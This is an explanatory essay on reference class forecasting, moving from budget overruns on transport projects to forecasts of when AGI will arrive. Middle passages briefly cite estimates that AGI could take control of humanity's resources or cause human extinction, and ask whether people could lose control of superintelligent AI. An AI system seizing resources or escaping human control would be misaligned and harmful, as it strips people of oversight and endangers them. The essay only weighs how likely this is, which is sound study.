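# Reference classes and analogies in forecasting when advanced AI will arrive

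## What is the outside view, and how does it forecast ordinary projects?

A reference class is a set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to predict how a new case will turn out. A publisher who expects a first novel to sell about as well as other first novels is relying on a reference class. Psychologists call this kind of forecast the outside view and contrast it with the inside view, a forecast based on the details of the case, such as the novel's plot, author and quality of prose. Since 2004, British transport planners have used a formal version of the outside view, called reference class forecasting, to correct their budgets. When there is no reference class, forecasters sometimes use an analogue, a single past case that looks similar enough to be informative.

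People have also used these tools to forecast the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. AGI has few or no close precedents, so it is unclear how much the tools can help. That depends a good deal on why they work for road and railway projects, when they do work.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other named level of AI, will arrive. A careful forecaster gives a probability for each year, because a single date hides the forecaster's uncertainty. The forecast also depends heavily on how the target is defined. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median respondent gave even odds that machines would outperform humans at every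 task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires the economy to put the machines to work, the median date was 2116, 69 years later. Most forecasters have since moved their dates earlier.

### The planning fallacy

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman tells the standard story illustrating the two views in *Beware the ‘inside view’*. In the 1970s he convinced officials at the Israeli Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course in judgement and decision making, and he put together a team to write the textbook. After a year of Friday meetings, the team had outlined the syllabus, written a couple of chapters and run a few trial lessons, and everyone felt that things were going well. Kahneman then asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to hand a finished draft to the ministry. The guesses clustered around two years, ranging from one and a half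 to two and a half.

One member of the team, Seymour Fox, was an expert on curriculum development and knew how several similar teams had fared. Kahneman asked him to recall those teams at the same stage. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that the ones he could recall finishing had all taken seven to ten years. Kahneman asked whether their own team was better than the others, and Fox thought it was slightly below average. The team talked for a few minutes and then carried on as if nothing had happened. They finished the book eight years later, by which time the ministry had lost interest, and no school ever used it.

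Oddly, Fox had the information for both forecasts all along. Minutes earlier he had written down a figure close to everybody else's, and until Kahneman's question it had not occurred to him that the history of other teams was relevant. The story is weaker evidence that the outside view is accurate, because Kahneman himself calls the closeness of Fox's forecast "surely a fluke", and one case could not establish a method anyway.

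There is better evidence that people underestimate their projects than that the outside view corrects the error. The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate the time and cost of one's own plans even when one knows that similar plans overran. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Garbuio and Lovallo, 2009) describes an experiment in which psychology students were asked for a realistic prediction of when they would finish their honours theses. They took 55 days on average, 22 more than they had predicted, and 70% of them were late, even though they were asked towards the end of the year, when they should have known what most of the work involved. Firms with experienced engineers do no better. Researchers at RAND examined 44 "pioneer" chemical process plants owned by companies such as 3M, DuPont and Texaco, and found that construction had cost more than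 twice the initial estimates. A year after start-up, 21 of the plants were still producing less than three quarters of their intended output.

In *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American defence research agency, Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1977) offered an explanation for why people ignore a record they know. They argued that a building opens on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes, the weather is good enough and many other things go right. Planners dismiss each possible mishap because it is unlikely, but the chance that at least one occurs can be large. With ten independent mishaps at 5% each, it is about 40%. Planners who sense this usually add some slack, but usually too little, because they anchor on their original estimate and don't adjust it enough.

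A forecaster using the outside view looks at how long similar projects usually take, without trying to list what could go wrong with this one. Those figures already reflect delays that nobody could have predicted (in the textbook's case, divorces, illnesses and trouble with bureaucracies), because the other projects had unexpected delays of their own.

### Reference class forecasting, step by step

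The Danish planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg turned this idea into a budgeting procedure, which he describes in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2006). He could draw on the estimated and actual costs of 258 rail, road, bridge and tunnel projects in 20 countries, which he and his collaborators had collected by 2005. Flyvbjerg reports in *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2005) that nine out of ten of these projects had cost more than planned.

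The planner first chooses a reference class. It must be broad enough to yield usable statistics but narrow enough that its members resemble the new project, and meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. In its 2004 guidance, the British Department for Transport grouped schemes that had a statistically similar risk of overrun. It put motorways with bus lanes and cycle paths, and metros with high-speed rail. Schemes in the same group can differ physically as long as their budgets go wrong by similar percentages.

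The planner next works out the distribution of outcomes in the class. For each finished project, the planner calculates the percentage by which the final cost, in constant prices, exceeded the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Sorting these percentages shows what share of projects stayed within any given overrun. Among the 172 roads in Flyvbjerg's class, 40% overran by no more than 10%, and 80% by no more than 32%.

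The planner then places the new project in that distribution. Without special evidence, the planner treats it as an ordinary member of the class, as likely as any other to go well or end in disaster. Flyvbjerg allows an exception only for managers who can show that they estimate costs significantly better than their colleagues did, and he adds that managers with a worse record should make a larger correction.

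Last, someone has to decide how much risk of overrun is acceptable. That decision fixes the uplift, the percentage that the planner adds to the original estimate. If a 20% risk is tolerable, the planner looks up the overrun that 80% of past projects stayed within and adds that. As a formula:

budget = estimate × (1 + uplift)

A road that engineers estimate will cost £100 million therefore needs a budget of £115 million for a 50% chance of staying within it, £132 million for an 80% chance and £145 million for a 90% chance. A government with many projects might accept a 50% chance, since savings on one can pay for overruns on another. A city building its only tram line has no other projects to offset an overrun, so it should want more certainty. The table compares the average overruns with the uplifts that Flyvbjerg derived for the department, though the two are based on slightly different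 sets of projects.

| Class | Projects | Average overrun (standard deviation) | Uplift for a 50% risk of overrun | Uplift for a 20% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 58 | 44.7% (38.4) | 40% | 57% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 33 | 33.8% (62.4) | 23% | 55% |
| Roads | 167 | 20.4% (29.9) | 15% | 32% |

In every row, the average is higher than the uplift for even odds, which is the median overrun, because a minority of very bad projects raises the average. The department had much less information about software. Its guidance gave a range of 10% to 200% for IT projects, with no probability distribution.

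### The Edinburgh tram

The first recorded use of these figures was in October 2004, when the engineering firm Ove Arup reviewed the business case for Edinburgh's Tram Line 2 for a committee of the Scottish Parliament. The promoter, a company owned by the city council, had estimated a base cost of £255 million and added £64 million, or 25%, for contingencies and optimism, for a total of about £320 million.

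Arup applied the rail uplifts to the £255 million estimate. Even odds of staying within budget required a 40% uplift, to £357 million, and 80% confidence required 57%, to £400 million. The promoter had allowed only 25%. Arup thought its corrected figures were probably still too low, because the uplifts apply to estimates made at the time of decision. Line 2 had not yet reached an outline business case, and estimates made that early tend to be further off.

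Edinburgh never built Line 2 as the promoter had costed it in 2004. By 2007 the plan was for a line from the airport through the city to the waterfront, with a branch to follow. Audit Scotland (2007) reported an expected cost of £593.8 million for the whole scheme, based on estimates that had gone through "robust testing". The main line alone had a budget of £545 million and was due to open in 2011, according to Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram*. A shortened version opened in 2014, stopping at York Place in the city centre. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Findings in Fact and Recommendations* put its cost at £835.7 million. With the missing stretch to Newhaven, the inquiry expected the total to pass £1,043 million, which is 91% over the £545 million budget.

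The £835.7 million cost and Arup's £400 million forecast cover different routes and are in different years' prices, so comparing them directly is not a fair test of the forecast. It is fairer to apply the 57% uplift to the later budget of £545 million. That gives about £856 million, enough for the truncated line but far too little for the whole one. This is still rough, because the uplifts are meant for a base estimate in constant prices. But the method would have given the council roughly the right scale of loss, which the conventional estimate did not.

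The Herald reported that the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry criticised the project's promoter for failing to follow the rules on optimism bias in successive versions of the business case, which led it to underestimate the cost. The company had instead counted on removing the risks by completing the design before the main construction began, but the inquiry's *Risk and optimism bias* chapter records that this did not happen. This is a clear example of the inside view, because the planners relied on a specific reason to expect that their project would avoid the usual problems.

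### How far to trust one's own judgement

Flyvbjerg's uplift more or less ignores what the planner knows about the particular project. That seems wasteful, since some of this knowledge must be worth something. Kahneman and Tversky had proposed a way to keep it, and their 1977 procedure has five steps: choose a reference class, assess its distribution, make an intuitive estimate for the case at hand, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and then pull the intuitive estimate towards the class average accordingly. The last step is a formula:

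corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

Here ρ is the correlation between predictions and outcomes for this kind of question. In practice it lies between 0 and 1. At 0, predictions are worthless and the forecaster should give the class average every time, while at 1 they are perfect and the forecaster should keep the intuitive estimate.

Their example is a publisher who expects a manuscript to sell 12,000 copies, in a category where books sell 4,000 on average. Few people can estimate a correlation directly, so the analyst asks how often the publisher could say in advance which of two manuscripts would sell better. If the answer is 80% of the time, doubling that proportion and subtracting one gives a rough estimate of ρ, 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000) = 8,800 copies. A publisher who could pick the better seller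 only 60% of the time would have a ρ of 0.2 and should forecast 5,600.

The same reasoning applies to the range around a forecast, where people are badly overconfident. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky reviewed, respondents gave ranges they were 98% sure contained the true value, but the truth typically fell outside more than a quarter of the time. The proposed correction is to take the range of outcomes in the whole class and multiply its width by √(1 − ρ²). With a ρ of 0.4 that factor is 0.92, so a forecaster with moderately useful knowledge of the case should give a range only 8% narrower than someone who knows only the category. Many of Kahneman and Tversky's students found this result hard to accept.

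Kahneman and Tversky concede that a forecaster who always leans towards the average will never predict anything exceptional. But they argue that a fallible judge can catch a few real exceptions only by wrongly predicting many others, and that this is usually not worthwhile. Their argument holds if errors in both directions do about equal harm. Someone who publishes a thousand novels loses little by missing the occasional best-seller. When one exceptional outcome matters more than all the ordinary ones together, it is less clear that the forecaster should accept missing it, although that is a reason to prepare for the outcome, not to think it more likely.

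The formula also has a limit, as the textbook team's case shows. If the average for teams that finished is eight and a half years and the intuitive guess is two, a ρ of 0.6 gives a corrected forecast of 4.6 years, which is still much too short. The formula assumes that guesses across the class are right on average and merely too extreme. If every team Fox remembered had also expected to finish in two years, a guess of two years carries no information about this team, and the forecast should move all the way to the average. Flyvbjerg's uplifts correct for this kind of shared bias, because they measure the gap between what planners expected and what they got. A forecaster who suspects that guesses are both biased as a group and too extreme individually has to correct for both errors.

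### How well the method has done

Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged that nobody had systematically evaluated their procedure, and they offered it as a suggestion for better practice. Some of the later support is indirect. Flyvbjerg recounts an experiment in which new college students rated how well they would do compared with others in their subject. On average, they expected to beat 84% of their peers. A second group first reported their own entrance scores and those of their peers, and their average expectation was 20% lower. This reminder of the outside view made students more realistic, though they were still overconfident. The task was also very different from forecasting when a railway will open.

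Direct tests compare the method's forecasts with conventional ones on real projects. In *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2018) write that a dozen independent evaluations support the method. In the most explicit of these, a 2016 study of construction projects, Batselier and Vanhoucke found that reference class forecasting performed best for both cost and time. This is decent support, but weaker than "a dozen" suggests, because the article cites nine publications, three of them from Batselier. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and their colleagues had also all worked on the research they were defending.

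Flyvbjerg and his co-authors were responding to Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, who had attacked both their data and their method earlier in 2018. One complaint was that the original 258 projects did not represent transport projects in general. Flyvbjerg's group agrees, and had said so in 2002, but argues that true overruns are likely to be worse than the sample suggests, because managers who keep good records probably run better projects and managers with embarrassing figures have reason to withhold them. By 2016 the group had also enlarged the collection to 2,062 projects, now covering benefits as well as costs, and found the same pattern.

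The dispute about baselines is harder to dismiss. Flyvbjerg counts overruns from the decision to build, while the critics would count from the signing of the contract, by which time the estimate has often already risen. Both choices are legitimate, since the first helps show whether politicians knew what they were approving and the second whether contractors kept their word. But the base rate depends on that choice, and also on the sample. Flyvbjerg's group found overruns in 86% of projects. Love's own earlier study of 58 Australian projects found them in 95%, even measured from the contract. The Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, found them in 65% of 51 projects whose data it had gathered by hand, but in only 34% of 542 projects from a consultancy's database. Flyvbjerg and colleagues have good reason to reject the last figure, because the institute had excluded the 56 worst cases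 as outliers. Even so, anyone who had used that database in good faith would have formed a very different idea of what usually happens. Base rates can vary this way even for roads, which are about as easy to count as anything, so they will also vary for vaguer classes.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also called it a gross oversimplification to cover every uncertainty in a project with one lump-sum uplift. But a simple model often predicts better than a detailed one, and optimism enters through the details of one's own project. Critics also cite the Edinburgh tram as a failure of the method. Its defenders correctly reply that a forecast with 80% confidence should be exceeded one time in five. By the same reasoning, one success cannot confirm the method, and only a long run of forecasts can show whether the stated 80% was accurate.

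A more practical weakness is that people find ways around the correction. A post on the LSE blog describes how planners of HS2, the British high-speed railway, used their risk management plans to justify cancelling the adjustment, and warns that the unadjusted estimate stays in everyone's mind as an anchor. Flyvbjerg also foresaw that planners competing for scarce funds may underestimate costs on purpose and so not want a better forecast. An independent auditor can use reference class forecasting to expose a deliberately low figure, but these planners will not apply it to themselves unless someone penalises them for being wrong. A generous budget can also become less accurate, because contractors tend to spend a reserve once they know it exists.

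### What the method needs

Arup's tram forecast took one multiplication, but it depended on the collection of finished projects behind the 57%. Such a collection needs more cases than it first appears. A handful is enough for a rough estimate of the average, but not for estimating the risk of a very bad outcome, because in a class of ten projects only two make up the worst fifth. The cases must also be finished, or the forecaster must account for the unfinished ones. Fox's seven to ten years described only the teams that completed their books, and a forecast that left out the 40% who gave up would have looked empirical but been far too optimistic.

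The outcomes also have to be comparable. Costs in pounds are not comparable between a footbridge and a metro, so Flyvbjerg uses the percentage by which each project exceeded its budget. Kahneman and Tversky recommended the same measure for the development costs of new products. This method uses overruns on past plans to correct the present plan, so it works only where there is a budget or schedule to exceed.

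The outside view also relies on forecasting errors staying stable over time, a condition that is easy to overlook because transport meets it so well. Flyvbjerg found that cost estimates had not become more accurate in 70 years, so the overruns of old projects can predict those of new ones. If estimates had been improving steadily, the uplifts would have been too large by the time the department published them.

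Most projects meet these conditions better than their managers believe. A city's first tram may seem unprecedented to its planners, but many other cities have built trams. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most in such cases, though he admits that choosing a reference class is harder when the technology itself is new. Kahneman and Tversky described some forecasting problems as essentially unique, with little or no record of similar outcomes to draw on. One of their two examples was the date by which someone would find an effective cure for leukaemia. On a question like that, they wrote, the expert has to rely on the details of the case alone.

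## Does AI development belong to any reference class?

AGI belongs to several reference classes, and the difficulty is choosing between them. Nobody has built AGI before, so a forecaster has no list of earlier arrivals to consult. The same is true of Kahneman and Tversky's example, a cure for leukaemia, but such a cure also belongs to broader classes with many past members, such as medical advances and the goals of well-funded research programmes. AGI is likewise a new technology, a research goal and something that experts keep predicting.

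### The reference class problem

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, and the data don't determine which one is right. The Victorian logician John Venn illustrated the problem with invented statistics in which living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, but a doctor relying on the first would keep him at home, while a doctor relying on the second would send him to Madeira.

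Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who held that probabilities are frequencies, recommended using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. Smith's doctor should therefore look for figures on Englishmen with tuberculosis. The advice is sensible, and insurers do something similar when they group drivers by age and city. But it doesn't help when nobody has collected figures for the overlap between two classes, and the forecaster still has to judge when a class is too small for its statistics to be reliable.

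Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the reference class problem arises under every standard interpretation of probability, including the one that treats a probability as a degree of belief, or credence, instead of a frequency. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) similarly argues that someone who calls a probability a credence still has to work out which objective facts should constrain it.

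According to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, statistical tools can keep the problem of choosing a reference class small across a large set of predictions, even though they cannot solve it for any single one. An insurer with a million customers, for example, can check which way of grouping them predicted accidents best. Forecasters cannot do the same for AGI, because it will arrive at most once.

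### Four candidate classes for AGI

The choice of reference class can move a forecast of AGI's arrival by decades. One option is to class AGI with the tests researchers designed to be hard for AI. Sarma and colleagues write that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning the best systems score so high that the test no longer distinguishes between them. A forecaster who treats "virtually any cognitive task" as the next such test would expect AGI around the end of 2028.

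The comparison with electricity suggests a much later date. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, one that eventually changes most of the economy, and such changes have taken decades. About forty years passed between the first public power stations, in the early 1880s, and the surge in American factory productivity in the 1920s. Forty years from the release of ChatGPT in 2022 is 2062. This class is based on adoption times, so it is better suited to forecasting automated labour than what machines can do in a laboratory.

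A forecaster might also class AGI with long searches that have not yet succeeded. AI research began in 1956, 70 years ago. By a crude rule, such searches have even odds of lasting at least as long again, which would put the median arrival date at 2096.

The last reference class is past predictions of human-level AI. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Every such prediction whose date has passed was too early. This seems to be a reason to add some years to current predictions, though it doesn't show how many. But the record is less damning than it looks, because any prediction that expires before AGI arrives is bound to be wrong, so the record would look just as bad the day before AGI arrived.

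AGI belongs to all four classes, and each is a defensible choice. Preferring one over the others requires a reason other than the statistics.

### Must the cases share a mechanism?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, thinks cases belong in the same reference class only if they share a mechanism. In his mock-Socratic dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato argues that because waking follows sleep, life must follow death, so our souls must survive in Hades. A sceptic objects that dying and falling asleep are different processes, and Plato accuses him of behaving like a software manager who insists that his project is special.

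The sceptic answers that Kahneman's textbook ran late for much the same reasons as other textbooks, because the same kind of work produced them all. No such shared process connects death with sleep, and one could just as well compare a life to a candle, which does not relight the day after it burns out. People who disagree about a mechanism can at least derive predictions and test them, but if each finds a different reference class self-evident, they have no way to settle the dispute. Engineers landed a craft on the Moon without statistics on earlier landings because they understood the parts.

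Plato reasonably replies that engineers have earned this trust through a long record of calculations that worked. Without such a record, detailed reasoning may do worse than a crude comparison. The sceptic concedes that neither approach may work for some questions. Yudkowsky advises taking a "weak inside view" of such questions, which means picturing the causes and drawing only loose, qualitative conclusions where the evidence is lopsided. This may be honest, but it doesn't help much when someone needs a probability for each year.

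Yudkowsky has also proposed a test. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the forecaster is drawing an analogy and should not claim the authority of reference class forecasting. AGI fails this test when the class is benchmarks, which are all fixed sets of questions. It does better when the class is general-purpose technologies, because members such as steam engines and computers already have little in common. But when the members of a class vary this much, their outcomes usually vary widely too, so the base rate won't narrow the forecast much.

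The economist Robin Hanson, who has forecast AI from past jumps in the growth rate of the world economy, argues that it is far too easy to invent theories about matters remote from our experience. He thinks we should rely there on concepts that have already proved useful on matters we know well.

Luke Muehlhauser (2013), in *Model Combination and Adjustment*, gives an example that seems to favour Yudkowsky. For decades, the speed at which chips carried out successive operations kept rising, through several changes of technology. That record suggested the rise would continue, but anyone who understood how much heat the chips gave off would have expected it to stop around 2005, and it stopped in 2004. After a reader asked whether anybody had predicted this, a researcher working for Muehlhauser went through the industry's official roadmaps. In them, the industry's experts had identified the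 physical problems well ahead and dated them accurately. But the researcher found nobody who had predicted that the speed-up would stop, and the editions from 2001 to 2005 set targets for chip speed that proved far too high.

### Does AI extinction have a class, and does AGI?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no reference class exists for human extinction caused by AI. They call the difference from other forecasts "a matter of degree, not kind". Past coin tosses are an excellent guide to the next one. For car accidents, the choice of data might change the estimate by 20%, which is good enough for an insurer. Geopolitical events are harder to forecast, and extinction by AI is much harder still. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly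 accidents as reference classes, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us judge whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, or whether people would lose control of it.

Their essay is about existential risk. In a preface to the 2026 reposting, they say that their objection does not apply to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises a panel of experts that makes forecasts about AI. Some of the argument still applies to forecasts of when AGI will arrive. One of the unknowns they list is whether anyone can build superintelligent AI, and a forecaster of AGI faces a very similar one. Reference classes that give dates from 2028 to 2096 also fall far short of the insurer's standard.

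Other parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about extinction forecasts apply poorly to forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive. Humanity has never gone extinct, but new technologies have arrived many times, some sooner than experts expected and some later. People can also score forecasts of dates as those dates pass. Someone who gave a 60% chance of AGI by 2026 has already lost some credibility, whereas nobody would be alive to score a correct forecast of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about legitimacy, because a government that restricts people based on a probability owes them an explanation of how it was estimated, but they accept that rougher forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers.

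The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting tournaments, is more hopeful about predicting apparently unique events. Narayanan and Kapoor quote his example of Grexit, Greece's possible departure from the euro. No country had left the euro by 2015, so the event looked unprecedented. Tetlock points out that one could treat it as a failed negotiation, more narrowly as a country withdrawing from an international agreement, or more narrowly still as a forced currency conversion. He thinks base rates are useful even for events like the collapse of the Soviet Union. Both sides agree that uniqueness is a matter of degree, so they mainly disagree about how unique AI is.

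Tetlock has not always put it this way. In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (2019), Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues give a Greek exit as an example of an event without a reference class. They found that people could forecast such events anyway. Over four years, thousands of volunteers in their Good Judgment Project made more than a million forecasts on over 500 questions, and the combined forecasts favoured the correct outcome about 86% of the time.

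The project trained volunteers to consider several reference classes before they looked at the details of a question. It also selected the best forecasters, put them in teams and combined their answers with an algorithm, so its overall success doesn't show how much the reference classes contributed. The questions were also about events much nearer in time than AGI. For example, one question released in September 2011 was who would become president of Russia in 2012.

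### Combining several classes

If no single class is right, perhaps a forecaster should use several, as Muehlhauser proposes. The forecaster makes a prediction from each class or model, weights each by how relevant it seems, and adjusts the result for anything important about the particular case. He compares this to choosing a restaurant in an unfamiliar city from online reviews, a friend's opinion and a general liking for Asian food. He also suggests saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", as a reminder that somebody chose the class.

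This is better than betting everything on one comparison. But the weights come from intuition, and when the classes disagree badly the weights settle the answer. Suppose that the record of benchmarks implies a 70% chance of AGI by 2030 and the record of long searches implies 5%. With w as the weight on benchmarks, the combined probability is

P = w × 70% + (1 − w) × 5%

Equal weights give about 38%. Putting 80% of the weight on benchmarks gives 57%, and putting 20% on them gives 18%. Restaurant-goers can improve their weights by eating many dinners, but forecasters have no past arrivals of AGI to learn from.

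In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff used reference classes to estimate the danger from superhuman AGI, rather than its arrival date, and his results varied widely. He collected dozens of measures from classes such as newly intelligent species, known extinction threats, past inventions and defective products. Depending on how he interpreted and combined them, the probability that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The share of humanity's present resources that AGI would control ranged from 5% to 60%.

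Much of this spread comes from choices that seem minor. About half of all megafauna species, the very large animals, died out soon after humans arrived, so the base rate is 50% if the class is "humans". Freitas-Groff notes that the other great apes have caused no known extinctions, so the average across all eight great ape species is 6.25%. Across all 450 or so primate species, it is 0.11%. The method of averaging matters too. Over fifty years, the arithmetic mean across his extinction classes is 3.75%, while the geometric mean is 0.03%, more than a hundred times lower.

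Critics call this kind of dispute "reference class tennis", because each side can put forward its preferred class without answering the other's. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damning. Some classes are more plausible than others, and the exercise at least shows which ones a person must rely on to reach a high or low estimate. In his collection, the high estimates for extinction depend heavily on what humans did to other animals. Knowing this helps in evaluating an argument, but it doesn't give forecasters anything as definite as the 57% uplift that Arup could apply to a tram project.

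### What people call the outside view

Freitas-Groff counts Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which estimates how much computing power a human-level system would need, as a reference-class forecast "in some sense". *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) presents the same forecast as an inside view and contrasts it with Tom Davidson's outside view, which used four reference classes. Daniel Kokotajlo had already noticed this confusion in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021), where he made one list of things he had heard people call outside views and another of things he had heard them call inside views. Cotra's model was on both lists.

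Kokotajlo's list of things people call the "outside view" also included trend extrapolation, deference to experts, averages of several methods, and the feeling that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He guessed that only about 20% of uses of the term involved a reference class. His main complaint was that reference class forecasting had earned its good reputation in experiments, and people had extended that reputation to methods the experiments never tested. He recommended dropping the term and naming the method instead. If someone says "reference class", a listener will naturally ask which class and why it is the best one.

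Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, replied that in his experience people usually made clear which method they meant. He also thought that most of the methods on the list share a reliance on statistics or similar cases rather than a causal model of the thing itself. Deferring to experts, for instance, means relying on how often experts in that field turn out to be right. Garfinkel agreed that some people rely on such methods too heavily, but he suspected that most intellectuals use them too little, because causal arguments are more satisfying to make and show off their knowledge.

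Garfinkel gave an example from AI forecasting. Some people had argued that AI systems had recently become as intelligent as insects, at about the time computers matched the processing power of insect brains, and that human-level AI should therefore arrive once computers matched the human brain. Garfinkel pointed out that Hans Moravec, Rodney Brooks and Nick Bostrom had all made similar comparisons with insects by the end of the 1990s, and that Bostrom had dated insect-level AI to the 1970s. Clever people evidently find such comparisons easy to make. Another commenter objected that some of these remarks were little more than quips. Garfinkel accepted part of this and said that the old cases would matter less as people tested the new claim more rigorously.

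Kokotajlo seems right about the label. A forecaster who dislikes a date because it feels weird should not claim support from Flyvbjerg's work on railways. But Garfinkel made good use of insects as a reference class. He was checking one step in someone else's argument, not estimating a date for AGI, and he could find several cases that were alike for that purpose.

### Dividing AI development into parts

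The same approach works for AI development as a whole, because much of it consists of activities that people have done many times. For example, it requires building chip plants, data centres and power supplies, all of which have long histories. In a 2021 report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, John VerWey gathered construction times for 635 chip plants built around the world between 1990 and 2020. The plants took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production. In the United States the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s.

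An American plant that breaks ground in January 2027 should therefore start production around July 2029 if it takes as long as the American plants of the 2010s, or November 2028 if it matches the worldwide average. The choice of reference class still matters, but it moves this forecast by eight months, compared with 68 years for AGI. The American trend also shows why forecasters should prefer recent cases, since an average over all three decades would hide the slowdown.

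New power projects have slowed down even more. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that a typical American power project completed in 2023 had taken nearly five years from requesting a grid connection to starting commercial operation, compared with under two years in 2008. Data centre developers can avoid some of this delay by generating power on site, in which case gas turbine projects are a better reference class than grid connections. For the data centres themselves, a forecaster could compare planned and actual opening dates, as Flyvbjerg did with budgets. The newest sites are much larger than most finished ones, but they still depend on permits, transformers and electricians.

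Releasing a model is also fairly repetitive. AI companies have released many models, so an outsider can look at the gaps between releases, and a company can compare its internal deadlines with the actual dates. This may give a reasonable date for the next release, but it is little help in predicting what the new model will be able to do.

Reference classes are much weaker for research goals. The two-year figure for benchmarks describes tests that people chose to set, often because systems were already making some progress on them. A class of goals chosen decades in advance would include many more failures, which people tend to forget. Goals can also change as researchers approach them. Doctors can now cure most children with the most common childhood leukaemia, while some adult forms still kill most patients, so it is hard to say what date would have made a forecast of "a cure for leukaemia"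 correct. People could easily disagree in the same way about whether a forecast of AGI was correct.

Many forecasters extrapolate from trends instead. Sarma and colleagues cite research finding that the length of research-like tasks AI systems could complete on their own had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Anyone who uses this trend to forecast AGI needs a reason to think that it will continue and that the ability to complete long enough tasks amounts to AGI.

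The arrival of AGI has no past cases, and the reference classes for other parts of AI development can't simply be combined into one for AGI. But they can correct assumptions within a more detailed forecast. If a model of AI progress assumes that a new American chip plant will start producing a year after construction begins, VerWey's figures are a strong reason to move that step later. How much this delays the forecast for AGI depends on whether chip supply is limiting progress, which we can't learn from records of finished chip plants.

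## What date follows if AGI is treated as one more ambitious technology?

To get a date from reference classes, a forecaster has to turn a vague finding, such as "goals like this usually took decades", into a probability for each year. Tom Davidson developed a way to do this in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. He imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and who has since been told only, once a year, how much effort is going into AI and whether anybody has built AGI. He then asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by the end of 2036.

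Davidson put the probability of AGI by 2036 at about 8%. He chose that year because his organisation's chief executive had said in 2016 that transformative AI had a more than 10% chance of arriving within twenty years. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost no more than a human doing the same work.

The person in isolation knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson left this knowledge out on purpose because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust for evidence about actual systems.

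### Laplace's rule of succession

The model grew out of a problem posed by the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He treated each day as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assumed that before the first trial every chance from 0 to 1 was equally likely. The probability of another sunrise is then (N + 1)/(N + 2). We can read the formula as giving the observer two imaginary observations to start with, one sunrise and one failure to rise.

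For AGI the trials are years of research, and so far they have all failed. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next one is 1/(n + 2). There had been 64 failed years by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66. The chance of getting through all sixteen years to the end of 2036 without AGI was

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81 ≈ 80%

which leaves about 20% for AGI by 2036.

Davidson thinks this is much too high because the same rule, applied in 1956 with no failures yet, gives a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects hardly ever succeed that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Davidson accepts the founders' optimism about the field as some reason for a higher starting figure, but not one as high as 50%. Because the rule's starting probability is far too high, its estimate is still too high after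 64 failures.

The rule also gives different answers depending on how long each trial is. With one-year trials, the chance of AGI in the first ten years is 91%. It rises to 99% with one-month trials and falls to 83% with two-year trials.

The same reasoning produces the crude rule that a search will continue for about as long as it has already lasted, which put AGI's median date at 2096. Davidson compares this to seeing a month-old building and guessing that it will stand for another month. Even before learning the building's age, we know that most buildings last far longer than a month.

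### The four inputs

Davidson kept Laplace's structure but let the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule had fixed.

The most important input is the first-trial probability, the chance one would have given the first year of effort of producing AGI. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2, and Davidson's central figure is 1/300.

The next input is the number of virtual successes, the imaginary successes that the forecaster starts with. The fewer there are, the faster failures lower the estimate. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and fifty years pass without success. With one virtual success, the annual chance falls to 1/150. With 0.1, it falls to 1/600, which Davidson considers an overreaction, since fifty failures are not very surprising if the chance each year was 1/100. With ten, it falls only to 1/105, which seems too small a change. He mostly uses one virtual success, and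 sometimes 0.5.

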